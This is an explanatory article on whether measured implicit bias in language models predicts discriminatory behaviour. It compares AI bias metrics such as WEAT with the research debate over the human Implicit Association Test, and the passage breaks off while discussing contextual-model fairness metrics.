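# Does subtle measured bias in language models predict harmful behaviour?

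## What is measured, what is feared, and the terms needed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of human text and pick up its stereotypes. Developers then train the models further to keep prejudice out of their answers, and this mostly works on direct questions. For example, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement "women are bad at managing people". But when a researcher gives such a model a list of words and two names, it tends to pair *home* and *wedding* with Julia and *management* and *salary* with Ben. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both results.

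The same pattern appears in models newer than GPT-4. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026), seven later models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender". *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) examines which names models associate with Straattaal, a Dutch street variety. Larger and newer models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1, linked it most strongly to names that suggest a migration background.

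A *covert-bias metric* infers bias from indirect asymmetries in a model's outputs or probabilities, without asking the model for its view of a group. Many such tests yield an *association score*, which measures how strongly a model (or a person) links a group with an attribute, such as women with home. A sorted word list harms nobody by itself, but people fear that the same model will pass over women for management jobs or nudge its users into doing so. Bai and colleagues call the score a first indicator of a possible problem and say that whether it predicts behaviour is debated for both language models and people. Psychologists have long argued over whether people's implicit bias scores predict discrimination.

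### From a score to a harm

Suppose a company asks a chatbot to help choose staff for a management course, and Julia and Ben have equally good records. For the association to cost Julia her place, a whole chain has to hold:

1. The model associates men with management more than it does women.
2. The association changes the output in the real task, so the model ranks Ben above Julia.
3. A person sees the ranking.
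4. The ranking changes what that person believes or decides.
5. The changed decision does harm: Julia misses a course she should have had.

Each link can fail. A model can hold an association and not use it, particularly when the file it is given contains better evidence than a name. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found something close to this with Chilean surnames. Most of the eight models tested strongly associated upper-class surnames with high status, but their decisions about otherwise identical candidates barely changed with the surname.

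By contrast, Hodel, West and Caliskan (2026), in *RPAM*, found a strong relationship between their *upstream metric* and biases in *downstream behaviour* in three models, the oldest of them GPT-2. An upstream metric is a bias score taken from a model's internal representations or word probabilities before it does any task. Downstream behaviour is what a model does in a task and what people then believe or do because of it. Association scores are therefore related to biased output in some settings but not in others, and we can't tell from the score alone which kind of setting we are in.

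*Exposure* is how often real users encounter the biased output. In one of Bai and colleagues' decision tasks, a young married couple, Julia and Ben, are running two workshops, and the model must say who should lead which. Few people will ever ask a chatbot that. In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica suggests judging a demonstration of bias partly by how likely its task is to come up in practice. By that standard, a demonstration in which the model summarises and ranks résumés would count for much more.

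A reader who does see the ranking may ignore it or may have already chosen Ben. A changed output is also not necessarily bad. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues point out in *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) that software for detecting heart conditions should treat men and women differently, because the conditions differ between them.

The five-step chain fits what van der Wal and colleagues, following Barocas and others, call *allocative* harm, an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. They also describe *representational* harm, where a system portrays a group in a demeaning way or fails to recognise it at all. The chain leading to representational harm is shorter. If a chatbot produces a degrading description of disabled people and a disabled person reads it, the harm has arguably happened by step three, whether or not anyone's decision changes.

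### When the model decides and when it advises

A model's output can sometimes cause harm without a person acting on it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, note that organisations are building language models into systems that let the models make real decisions. When a model screens applications and rejects some before any human opens them, the harm doesn't depend on persuading anyone, so steps three and four don't apply.

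An older and much simpler computer system shows how directly this route can lead to harm. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a Human Rights Watch finding about Universal Credit, the British benefits scheme. The software added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would get less support. The error involved no stereotype, and it could reduce a claimant's support even if nobody believed the figure.

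On the other route, the model informs a person who makes the decision. COMPAS, a risk tool used in the American justice system, scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten, and a judge can weigh or disregard that score. Chatbots that summarise a candidate's interview or explain a tax proposal to a voter also inform a person's decision. That person may correct a slant in the model's output, but may also trust the model too much or carry the slant into later decisions made without it.

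The two routes need different evidence because they have different *criteria*, meaning the behaviour or harm that a tester wants the score to predict. Where the model decides, the natural criterion is the *decision gap*, the difference in a model's decisions between cases that are identical except for a group signal such as a name. Where the model advises, a decision gap is not enough, and somebody also has to measure what users believe or do after reading the output, compared with what they would have believed or done without it. A good result on one route does not carry over to the other. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that researchers must recheck a measuring instrument whenever they use it in a new context.

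### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which a test gives the same score when someone repeats or rewords it. Jacobs and Wallach describe a statistical model of teaching quality that gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so most of the difference almost certainly came from the model. Bias tests for language models have a similar problem. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that bias scores shift when the tester merely rephrases the prompt.

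Reliability is the share of the variance in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences between the people or models tested. If real differences have a variance of 4 and noise has a variance of 1, reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.8.

That definition has an awkward consequence, which *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes in human psychology. A task that produces the same effect in nearly everyone makes a dependable experiment but ranks individuals badly, because they hardly differ. The same should apply to language models. If every model scores between 0.60 and 0.65 on a word test, that is good evidence that they all have the association, but it is nearly useless for working out which of them will treat job applicants worst.

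*Construct validity* is whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. Van der Wal and colleagues describe one way a bias test can end up measuring competence instead. A small model that cannot follow the instructions may answer more or less at random, and on a scale from −1 to 1 random answers average 0, which is also the score of a perfectly unbiased model. Evidence of construct validity is patchy across AI testing. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4 per cent came with any such evidence.

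*Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts its criterion. In Jacobs and Wallach's example, height has some predictive validity for weight because taller people generally weigh more. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) links the term to performance in real deployment. Suppose we test 20 models. If 9 of the 10 with the highest association scores are also among the 10 with the largest decision gaps, the score predicts the gaps well. If only 5 are, it predicts them no better than chance.

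*Incremental validity* is what a test predicts beyond what a simpler or more direct measure already predicts, an idea that Zhu traces to the psychologist Lee Sechrest in 1963. If a direct check of hiring decisions explains 20 per cent of the variation in how models later treat real applicants, and adding the association score raises that to 21 per cent, the increment is one percentage point. This standard is hard for covert-bias metrics to meet because the direct measure is often easy to run. A researcher can send the model the same résumés under the names Julia and Ben and count how often it favours each. A covert metric is useful mainly where nobody can list the relevant decisions in advance, which is roughly the argument that Bai and colleagues make for theirs.

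### Correlation, effect size and the cost of noise

Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear (straight-line) relationship. Squaring *r* gives the *variance explained*, the share of the variation in one quantity that its linear relationship with the other accounts for. An *r* of 0.3 gives 0.09, so the score accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in the criterion.

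Correlations shrink quickly along a chain. If each stage depends only on the one before it, and linearly, the correlation between the first and last stages is the product of the correlations in between. Four fairly strong links of 0.5 each give about 0.06, or 0.4 per cent of the variance. Strong evidence for one link is therefore only limited evidence for the whole chain. Real chains don't fit these assumptions exactly, and a tiny correlation can still matter when a system handles a great many people. Wrongly reversing one decision in 200 affects 5,000 people in a million.

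The usual measure for comparing two groups is the *effect size d*. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) defines it as the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within the groups. For example, people who read a slanted answer might rate a policy at 55 out of 100 on average, while people who read a neutral one rate it at 50. If the standard deviation is 20, *d* is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25.

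Noise pulls all of these figures towards zero. The standard model of testing treats each observed score as a true score plus an independent random error, and from it follows the attenuation formula, which Karvelis and Diaconescu give for correlations:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

*Reliability of individual differences in distractor suppression driven by statistical learning*, a study of human attention, reports a reliability of 0.26 for one measure and 0.68 for another. The square root of their product is about 0.42. A true correlation of 0.5 between the two would therefore be expected to appear as 0.5 × 0.42, or 0.21, and a perfect correlation as only 0.42.

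Anyone defending a bias test with a poor record can sometimes fairly appeal to this formula, because the true correlation may be decent even when the observed one is low. Testers can correct for the noise, and the *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, calls the result an adjusted validity coefficient. But the adjusted figure describes a test without noise, and an auditor has to work with the actual test. Noise is also a weaker excuse when the test is for chatbots rather than people. A person will sit a test once or twice, while a tester can give a model a thousand rewordings and average the answers, which removes much of the random error. Some errors can also raise the observed correlation. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that when two tests share a format, the shared method can produce a correlation between scores that has nothing to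 do with bias.

A result near zero also needs care, because a small or noisy study can easily miss an effect. In an *equivalence test*, which is stricter, the researcher fixes a margin in advance and tests whether the effect is smaller than that. Abdullah X chose a margin of 0.10 standard deviations. With that margin, an estimate of 0.02 with an uncertainty range from −0.05 to 0.09 is evidence that any effect is negligible. If the range were −0.30 to 0.34, the same estimate would be too imprecise to tell whether the effect is negligible.

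### Instructed and default slant

Most experiments on whether a biased chatbot changes users' minds study *instructed slant*, which is bias the experimenter adds on purpose, typically with a hidden prompt telling the model to favour one side. The experimenter can then choose the direction and strength of the bias, and compare users of the slanted model with users of the unaltered model. Most audits of models look for *default slant*, which is the bias a model shows without being told to.

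Audits of default slant address the earlier links of the chain, and experiments with instructed slant address the later ones, where a person reads something and changes their mind. To conclude from the two together that ordinary chatbots are persuading people, we would also need to know that their default slant is strong enough to have the same effect as the instructed slant, and that users encounter it often enough.

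Running the auditor's metric on the experimenter's model could narrow the gap. Van der Wal and colleagues propose something similar as a check on construct validity, since a sound bias measure should give a higher score to a model built to be biased than to regular ones. Suppose the instructed model scored 0.8 and moved its readers by 8 points, while the default model scored 0.1. Simple proportion would predict that the default model moves its readers by 1 point. That prediction is a guess, because twice the score need not mean twice the bias, and readers may resist a blatant slant that they would have accepted in a subtler form.

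## The Implicit Association Test and discrimination by people

The psychologists' argument has mostly been about one test, the *Implicit Association Test*, or IAT, which uses how quickly people sort words and pictures to infer what they associate with a group. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the test, and researchers have since compared its scores with people's behaviour in hundreds of studies. No covert-bias metric for language models has been compared with behaviour in nearly as many studies, although several copy the IAT's design.

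### How the test works

The IAT relies on a principle from the 19th-century scientist F. C. Donders: the easier a mental task is, the faster people do it and the fewer mistakes they make. Lane, Banaji and colleagues (2007), in *Understanding and Using the Implicit Association Test*, explain the original version, which compares flowers with insects. Words appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant sorts each one as fast as possible by pressing a left or a right key. The meaning of the keys changes from stage to stage:

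| Stage | Left key | Right key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | flower | insect |
| 2 | good | bad |
| 3 and 4 | flower or good | insect or bad |
| 5 | bad | good |
| 6 and 7 | flower or bad | insect or good |

Stages 1, 2 and 5 only teach participants the keys. Most people prefer flowers to insects, so for them stages 3 and 4 are *congruent*, meaning that things that go together in their minds share a key. Stages 6 and 7 are *incongruent*, and most people sort more slowly in them. Researchers also run the pairings in the opposite order to check that the order alone doesn't produce the difference. In the race version, the categories are Black and White people instead of insects and flowers. Nobody asks participants what they think of either group during the sorting.

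Greenwald, Nosek and Banaji (2003) introduced the usual score, called *D*. It is the average response time in the incongruent pairing minus the average in the congruent pairing, divided by the standard deviation of all response times across both pairings.

Suppose Anna takes the race version and, to keep the sums short, presses a key only four times in each pairing. When "White" shares a key with "good", her times are 500, 700, 800 and 1,000 milliseconds, an average of 750. When "Black" shares a key with "good", they are 600, 800, 900 and 1,100, an average of 850. The standard deviation of all eight times is 200, so:

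*D* = (850 − 750) ÷ 200 = 0.5

Someone who took exactly twice as long over everything would have a gap of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 400, and would also score 0.5. Without the division, slow people would look more biased simply because they are slow. (A real test has dozens of key presses in each pairing, and the full method also throws out implausibly long times.)

Anna's 0.5 is a little above average. Lane and colleagues report a mean *D* of 0.37 in favour of White people across about 733,000 race tests that visitors took on public websites between 2000 and 2006. The websites also asked visitors directly which group they preferred, and this stated preference for White people was less than half as strong, measured in standard deviations. The two measures were loosely related, with a correlation of 0.31.

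### What its supporters claimed

The 1998 paper made the modest claim that the IAT measures how strongly people associate two concepts with an attribute. But its title also described the test as measuring differences between individuals. Lane and colleagues pointed out that if those differences are real, people whose scores are more favourable to insects should be more likely to spend time with insects and look after them. By the same logic, people with higher scores on the race IAT should treat Black people worse.

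The public claims went further. The test's promoters called it a "window into the unconscious", according to *Willful Incompetence*, a post on the blog Replicability-Index by Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist and persistent critic of the test. Hillary Clinton raised implicit bias in a 2016 presidential debate and went on to say that it can have deadly consequences when Black men meet the police, as Krosnick, Stark and Scott (2024) note in *Report from the NSF Conference on Implicit Bias*.

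Evidence has weakened the claim that the test reveals unconscious attitudes. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited* (2024), a meta-analysis, strengthened the case that people are largely aware of the attitudes these tests measure. Schimmack says that Greenwald and Banaji themselves now use "implicit" to mean that the measurement is indirect, not that the bias is unconscious. Even if people know what their scores will be, the scores might still predict whom they will discriminate against, which has to be tested separately.

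### What the scores predict

A *meta-analysis* pools the results of many studies into one estimate. The first large one on the IAT, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test: III* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009), covered 122 reports with 14,900 participants. The behaviour studied ranged from consumer choices and voting to the treatment of people of other races. IAT scores predicted behaviour with an average correlation of 0.274. Self-report, which means asking people about their attitudes, predicted it better overall, with an average correlation of 0.361.

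For behaviour between Black and White people, the IAT was instead the better predictor. Its correlation with behaviour was 0.236, or 5.6 per cent of the variance, compared with 0.117, or 1.4 per cent, for self-report. The paper attributed the weaker self-report result to people shading their answers on sensitive subjects to make a good impression. The finding favoured the IAT in the area where its supporters most wanted an indirect test to work.

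In *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) later estimated the correlation between IAT scores and discrimination in Black–White studies at only 0.148, or about 2 per cent of the variance. They called IATs "poor predictors" and found that they predicted discrimination no better than simple questionnaires.

Most of the gap between 0.236 and 0.148 exists because the two teams counted different results. The 2009 team counted a correlation only if there was a stated reason to expect one. They left out, for example, a result on whether people think a particular Black student is better at sport than at academic work, because a test of preference for White people over Black people needn't predict that. Oswald and colleagues counted any result in which the behaviour was arguably a form of discrimination. Their pool therefore included 33 correlations between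 race IATs and how people judged or treated *White* people, which averaged roughly zero. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) applied the 2009 rules to the 2013 data, and the estimate rose to 0.204.

Fuller (2021) considers both rules defensible in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, a philosophical review of the dispute. Leaving out results that nobody expected to be positive seems fair, because a test hasn't failed if it doesn't predict something unrelated to what it measures. But Oswald and colleagues later replied that the researchers behind these studies held different theories, so relying on each one's expectations makes the pool of results inconsistent. Fuller adds that researchers sometimes invent their hypotheses after seeing the results, and that the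 broader rule may guard against this.

The 33 near-zero results also count against the test more than they first appear to, because a race IAT score depends on feelings about White people as much as on feelings about Black people. People are known to discriminate by favouring their own group, so the score should partly predict how they treat White people. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek concede that researchers have no strong theoretical basis for expecting it not to.

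I think the lower figure is more relevant for anyone who wants to use a bias score as a warning, though that depends on the use.

 

An auditor rarely knows in advance which behaviours a score should predict, and counting only the behaviours it was expected to predict will make the test look more predictive than it is.

*Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019) covered far more data, from 217 research reports and 36,071 people. Greenwald and Banaji were co-authors. In a statistical model that included both kinds of measure, the implicit measures had a coefficient of 0.14 and the explicit ones 0.11. If two people give the same answers on the questionnaire but their IAT scores differ by one standard deviation, their behaviour should therefore differ by about 0.14 standard deviations. Adding the IAT to self-report thus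 improves the prediction of behaviour, but only a little.

Results varied widely around these averages. The correlation was higher in studies that set out to test the link between score and behaviour, used the standard IAT with sharply opposed attributes, compared how people treated two groups rather than one, and chose a behaviour that closely matched the test. It averaged 0.37, or 14 per cent of the variance, in the 13 studies that did well on all these points, and 0.02 in the six that did badly on them. The correlation didn't depend on which group the study concerned or on whether people could control the behaviour. The Last of these findings is surprising because many theories hold that implicit bias should show up most in behaviour that people don't control.

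The correlation of 0.37 could be how well the IAT predicts behaviour when researchers use it properly. Selective publication could also have inflated it, since researchers who set out to find a correlation have more reason to publish when they find one. Thirteen studies are too few to tell, and Kurdi and colleagues report that most of the studies they reviewed were far too small.

A still larger meta-analysis, *Relative effects of implicit and explicit attitudes on behavior* (Phipps, Hagger and Hamilton, December 2025), covered 1,108 studies of behaviour in general, not only discrimination. Implicit and explicit attitudes each had a small effect of their own, and the explicit effect was larger. The researchers tested many conditions that might explain when implicit attitudes matter most, but few made a systematic difference, and a lot of variation between studies remained unexplained.

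### The rivals run a study together

Meta-analyses inherit the faults of the studies they combine, and by this point each side had a meta-analysis that supported it. In an *adversarial collaboration*, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree to publish the results whatever they are. Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026), in *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, ran one with 2,114 White Americans. The team included Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who had worked on the critical 2013 meta-analysis, and Eric Uhlmann, who had worked on the favourable 2009 one.

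Participants took several indirect tests, answered questions about their racial attitudes and completed established laboratory tasks that measure discrimination. The team ran the analysis in many defensible ways so that no one could choose a method for the answer it gave. Self-reported attitudes explained about 45 per cent of the variance in behaviour, and the indirect measures explained about a further 2.5 per cent.

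The indirect tests detected something that the questions did not, but asking people worked far better. This is nearly the reverse of the 2009 finding for race. The indirect tests did somewhat better among people with weak *executive function* (roughly, the ability to control one's own thoughts and actions) or little motivation to control their prejudice.

The 45 per cent figure describes the relationship between underlying attitudes and underlying behaviour, not between raw scores, because the statistical models correct for measurement error. The correction is large because the behaviour measures had weak reliability. Explaining 45 per cent of the variance corresponds to a correlation of about 0.67. If the questionnaires had a reliability of 0.9 and the behaviour tasks 0.3 (both invented figures), the correlation between raw scores would be only about 0.35. The correction also raises the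 figures for the indirect tests, so it doesn't explain why they predicted behaviour less well than the questionnaires.

Laboratory tasks also differ from job interviews. A person who openly prefers White people may act on that preference in an anonymous game but hide it from a human resources department. The collaborators agreed that the next step is to study organisations that hold people accountable for their decisions. They didn't agree on what the results meant in practice, and wrote that both optimistic and pessimistic readings were possible.

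### Lowering the score

If implicit bias causes discrimination, reducing it should reduce discrimination. Forscher and colleagues tested this in a 2019 meta-analysis of experiments that tried to change people's implicit scores. Many procedures changed the scores, at least for a short time, especially those that built new associations or gave people a goal. But they produced only trivial changes in behaviour, and the changes in scores did not account for them.

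This weakens the causal explanation but doesn't rule it out. Most of the experiments used a single brief session, and a few minutes of sorting pictures may change a test score without changing whatever produces the behaviour. The changes also fade quickly. *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2021) describes a study of nine such treatments on 18 university campuses. All nine lowered scores immediately, but none of the reductions lasted until the follow-up test. An experiment that lowered people's scores for a year and then measured their hiring decisions would be much more informative.

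A score can also predict behaviour without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain. Changing such a score need not change the behaviour, so a company that buys training to lower its employees' IAT scores is assuming that lower scores will lead them to discriminate less.

### Do small effects add up?

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek accept that the correlations are small to moderate. They argue that small effects can do a lot of damage when they apply to many people, or to the same person many times.

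Their main example of the former is police stops in New York. Across 76 precincts, officers stopped on average 38.2 per cent more of the Black population than of the White population, with a standard deviation of 38.4. If the IAT predicts this disparity with Oswald and colleagues' correlation of 0.148, the Black–White difference would be 9,976 stops a year smaller in a force whose officers all scored one standard deviation below the IAT average than in a force whose officers all scored one standard deviation above it. With the 2009 correlation of 0.236, it would be 15,908 stops a year smaller.

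They model repeated effects by assuming that someone who has probability *p* of getting through each of *k* hurdles has probability *p*^*k* of getting through them all. Suppose an employee from the majority passes each review with probability 0.99, and one from a minority with probability 0.98. After 25 reviews, 77.8 per cent of the majority and 60.3 per cent of the minority have passed every one, so a gap of one percentage point at each review has grown to more than 17 points.

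Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that IAT scores explain at most a small fraction of the variance even in controlled laboratories, and that the thought experiments depend on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions" about the world outside the laboratory.

The police example assumes that a correlation drawn largely from laboratory studies also holds for officers on the street. It also shows at most what might happen if the city hired different officers, not what would happen if it retrained the ones it has. Forscher and colleagues' results give little reason to hope that retraining would help.

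The hurdle formula applies only where a single failure eliminates someone. In many other processes, such as a job search, a single success is enough. If employers call back 10 per cent of applications from one group and 9 per cent from another, then after 25 applications each, about 93 per cent of the first group and about 91 per cent of the second will have had at least one call. The gap has grown from one percentage point to a little over two. Small effects sometimes compound into large ones, but whether they do depends on the particular process.

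Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek also compare the IAT's correlations to a legal standard. Under the *four-fifths rule*, American courts may look for illegal discrimination when one group gets a favourable outcome less than 80 per cent as often as another. If half of all applicants succeed and the groups are the same size, the 80 per cent threshold corresponds to a correlation of 0.111, which is smaller than even the critics' figure for the IAT.

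But the two correlations measure different things. The legal correlation is between an applicant's group and the outcome, so it measures discrimination itself. The IAT correlation is between a decision-maker's score and how much that person discriminates. If every manager at a firm favoured White applicants to exactly the same degree, the legal correlation could be large, but the IAT correlation would be zero because no manager would discriminate more than any other. The strength of the IAT correlation therefore doesn't show whether discrimination is rare or common.

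Their comparison with medicine has a similar weakness. In one trial, aspirin cut heart attacks among male doctors from 2.16 to 1.27 per cent, a correlation of 0.035, and they estimated that regular aspirin could prevent some 420,000 heart attacks in five years. But the researchers assigned aspirin at random, so the correlation measures its effect, whereas people's IAT scores are not randomly assigned. Fuller, who mostly sides with the defenders, acknowledges that the IAT correlations are compatible with implicit bias causing discrimination but don't establish it.

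Researchers agree more about the IAT's limits for judging individuals. When the same person takes the test twice, the two scores typically correlate at only 0.5 to 0.6. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek themselves warn that using the test to identify likely discriminators would lead to many mistakes.

### Shared methods

Schimmack questions the IAT's construct validity. He disputes the common argument that the IAT is a good measure of racial bias because it correlates well with other indirect measures, particularly other versions of the IAT. Two tests can agree because they share a flaw. In his example, two thermometers left in the sun agree with each other better than with a third in the shade, even though the one in the shade is right. Similarly, someone who is bad at switching between rules might score high on every version of the IAT, whatever they think of Black people.

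One can test this by checking whether the IAT also predicts behaviour better than less similar measures do. Schimmack examined a 2025 paper by Axt and colleagues that included four behavioural tasks. The race IAT correlated with them at 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11, while the Affect Misattribution Procedure, a quite different indirect test, correlated at 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12. The IAT predicted behaviour no better, so its strong agreement with a closely related test probably came largely from their shared method.

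Once he allowed for this, Schimmack estimated the correlation between the IAT and the underlying bias at about 0.3. If both follow a bell curve, about 60 out of 100 people with above-average bias would get an above-average score, compared with 50 by chance. He also found that whatever the indirect tests had in common correlated at about 0.8 with self-reported bias. If that is right, the tests mostly measure, with a lot of noise, bias that people will report if asked.

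Schimmack's estimates depend on his statistical model, and a different model might divide the scores differently. The raw correlations with behaviour are low whichever model is used.

### The bias of crowds

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg think that psychologists should look for bias in places rather than in individuals. On their *bias of crowds* view, an IAT score reflects which ideas come easily to mind, and this depends on a person's surroundings as well as on the person. They regard individual scores as mostly noise, but think the average score for a place is informative.

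Their best evidence comes from the 18 campuses. When the same students retook the test, their individual scores correlated at only 0.25 with their earlier ones, while the campus averages correlated at 0.72. When the researchers randomly reassigned students to imaginary campuses, the correlation between campus averages fell to about 0.25, so the original 0.72 must reflect real differences between campuses. Other studies have linked regional average scores to racial gaps in health, school discipline and police use of force. Scores are also higher in American counties where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860.

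Averages are reliable because averaging reduces the noise from differences between individuals. Suppose 1 per cent of the variance in scores lies between towns and 99 per cent lies between people in the same town. As a measure of the town, one resident's score has a reliability of 0.01. If we average the scores of 1,000 residents, the variance due to individual differences falls from 99 to 99 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.1. The reliability rises to 1 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.91, even though the differences between towns are no larger than before.

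Paul Connor and Ellen Evers object that this arithmetic needs no new theory. They think implicit bias is an ordinary trait of individuals that the IAT measures badly, and that more biased people happen to cluster in some places. They showed that average scores also differ by day of the week, with the most bias on Sundays and the least on Fridays. These differences have a stability of 0.95, although bias is surely not a property of Sundays. Payne and colleagues accept the arithmetic and reply that if discrimination did rise on Sundays, it would be worth knowing.

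The two sides disagree less than they seem to, and both accept that individual scores are very noisy. Neither side can infer a cause from the regional correlations. Counties with a history of slavery also have more segregation and larger racial gaps in poverty, and any of these might produce both the test scores and the unequal treatment.

### From people to models

Much of the IAT's trouble comes from having human subjects. A manager might hire four people a year and will never assess the same candidate twice under different names. Researchers therefore have very little evidence of how much that manager discriminates, which is one reason their measures of behaviour are so unreliable. Discrimination is often harder to measure than the bias score in people, but often just as easy to measure in models, because a tester need only swap the names on a résumé.

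The adversarial collaboration's result doesn't show that asking a model about its views will predict its behaviour better than a covert test. White Americans differ a lot in what they say about race, and those differences predict behaviour. Most models give much the same answers after training, and answers that hardly vary can't predict differences in their behaviour. A covert-bias metric might therefore easily outperform a questionnaire for models, yet add no information beyond a direct test of decisions.

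Psychologists also usually treat a person as having one attitude towards a group, which the IAT measures with error. It is less clear that a model has such an attitude. The same model can respond quite differently to a word-sorting game and to job applications, and averaging over a thousand word-sorting games only measures very precisely how it sorts words. The bias of crowds may be the better comparison. A model learns from the writing of a vast number of people, so its associations may be a stable record of that writing, much as a county's average score may be a record of its history.

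Scale makes the biggest difference. An applicant whom one biased manager turns down can try another firm, where the manager may have different prejudices or none. If a thousand firms use the same model, the applicant faces the same bias every time. One model may also make millions of decisions, and to that extent the argument of Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek is stronger for models than for people. But their argument is about the size of the gap, and a firm can't work out how large the gap is in its own model from a correlation between association scores and decisions across twenty models.

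The failed attempts to change people's behaviour by changing their scores are also a warning for developers. A company can train a model to pair *management* with Julia as often as with Ben, but it still has to check the hiring decisions to find out whether Julia is now more likely to get the job.

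## Bias scores inside language models and the tasks built on them

Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan adapted the IAT to software in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). Their *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT) replaces reaction times with a measure of how closely a program relates one word to another. WEAT became the most widely used upstream metric before anyone had systematically checked whether its scores predict the behaviour of applications built on the same word representations.

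### How WEAT works

A *word embedding* represents each word as a list of numbers, which a program learns from the contexts the word appears in. We can picture the list as an arrow. Words that appear in similar contexts get arrows that point in similar directions, and *cosine similarity* measures how similar the directions are. It is 1 for arrows pointing the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for arrows pointing in opposite directions. To calculate it, we multiply the matching numbers, add up the results and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0.96.

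WEAT needs two sets of target words, such as career words and family words, and two sets of attribute words, such as male words and female words. Each target word *w* gets a score:

*s*(*w*) = average cosine with the male words − average cosine with the female words

The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

*d* = (average *s* of the career words − average *s* of the family words) ÷ standard deviation of *s* over all the target words

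Here is an invented example with two words in each target set and one in each attribute set. Real tests usually have at least eight words in each set.

| Target word | Cosine with *he* | Cosine with *she* | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| management | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| salary | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| home | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.04 |
| wedding | 0.20 | 0.48 | −0.28 |

The career words average 0.16 and the family words −0.16, a difference of 0.32. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.2, so *d* is 1.6, out of a maximum of 2.

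If every *s* in the table were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and *d* would still be 1.6. A high score therefore means that the two sets of words separate cleanly by gender, but the gap between them may be tiny. The size of that gap might well affect an application built on the embedding.

### The first large test

Caliskan and her co-authors used WEAT to show that ordinary text contains human-like biases. Other researchers then began treating WEAT as a predictor of harm. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) call this shift "a somewhat muddy logical journey" in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. People removing bias from embeddings assumed that a lower WEAT score would make applications fairer, but Goldfarb-Tarrant's team knew of no research that had confirmed this.

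The team tested this by deliberately making embeddings more or less biased. One method changed the training text, for example by dropping some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper". The other adjusted the trained embedding directly, moving the vector for *she* away from the vector for *housekeeper*. After each change, the team measured WEAT again, built an application on the altered embedding and measured the application's bias. They repeated this for hundreds of trained models, using two common types of embedding, word2vec and fastText.

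One application identified the person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", *she* refers to the farmer, but a biased program may pick the nurse. The other detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For each application, the team compared groups on *precision* (how often the program is right when it flags something) and *recall* (the share of what it should find that it does find).

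No correlation between WEAT and application bias held across all the settings. In the pronoun task, the two had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec and none with fastText. In the English hate speech task, they had no overall relationship, though recall correlated positively with WEAT when the researchers had adjusted the trained word vectors and negatively when they had changed the training text. In Spanish, the only positive correlation appeared in one narrow subset, and the researchers attributed it to noise.

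Even the direction of the bias could depend on the type of embedding. Before any adjustment, the English hate speech detector built on fastText was 10 points more precise for tweets targeting men than for tweets targeting women, while the one built on word2vec was 4 points less precise for tweets targeting men.

### Newer models and conflicting scores

Word2vec gives each word a single vector, so *stick* has the same vector in "a stick" and "let's stick to". Models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector for each context. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 of these models. It measured how unequally each model treated different genders, races and religions, first with upstream metrics, usually called "intrinsic", and then with downstream, or "extrinsic", metrics in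 tasks such as detecting toxic comments and continuing sentences from Wikipedia.

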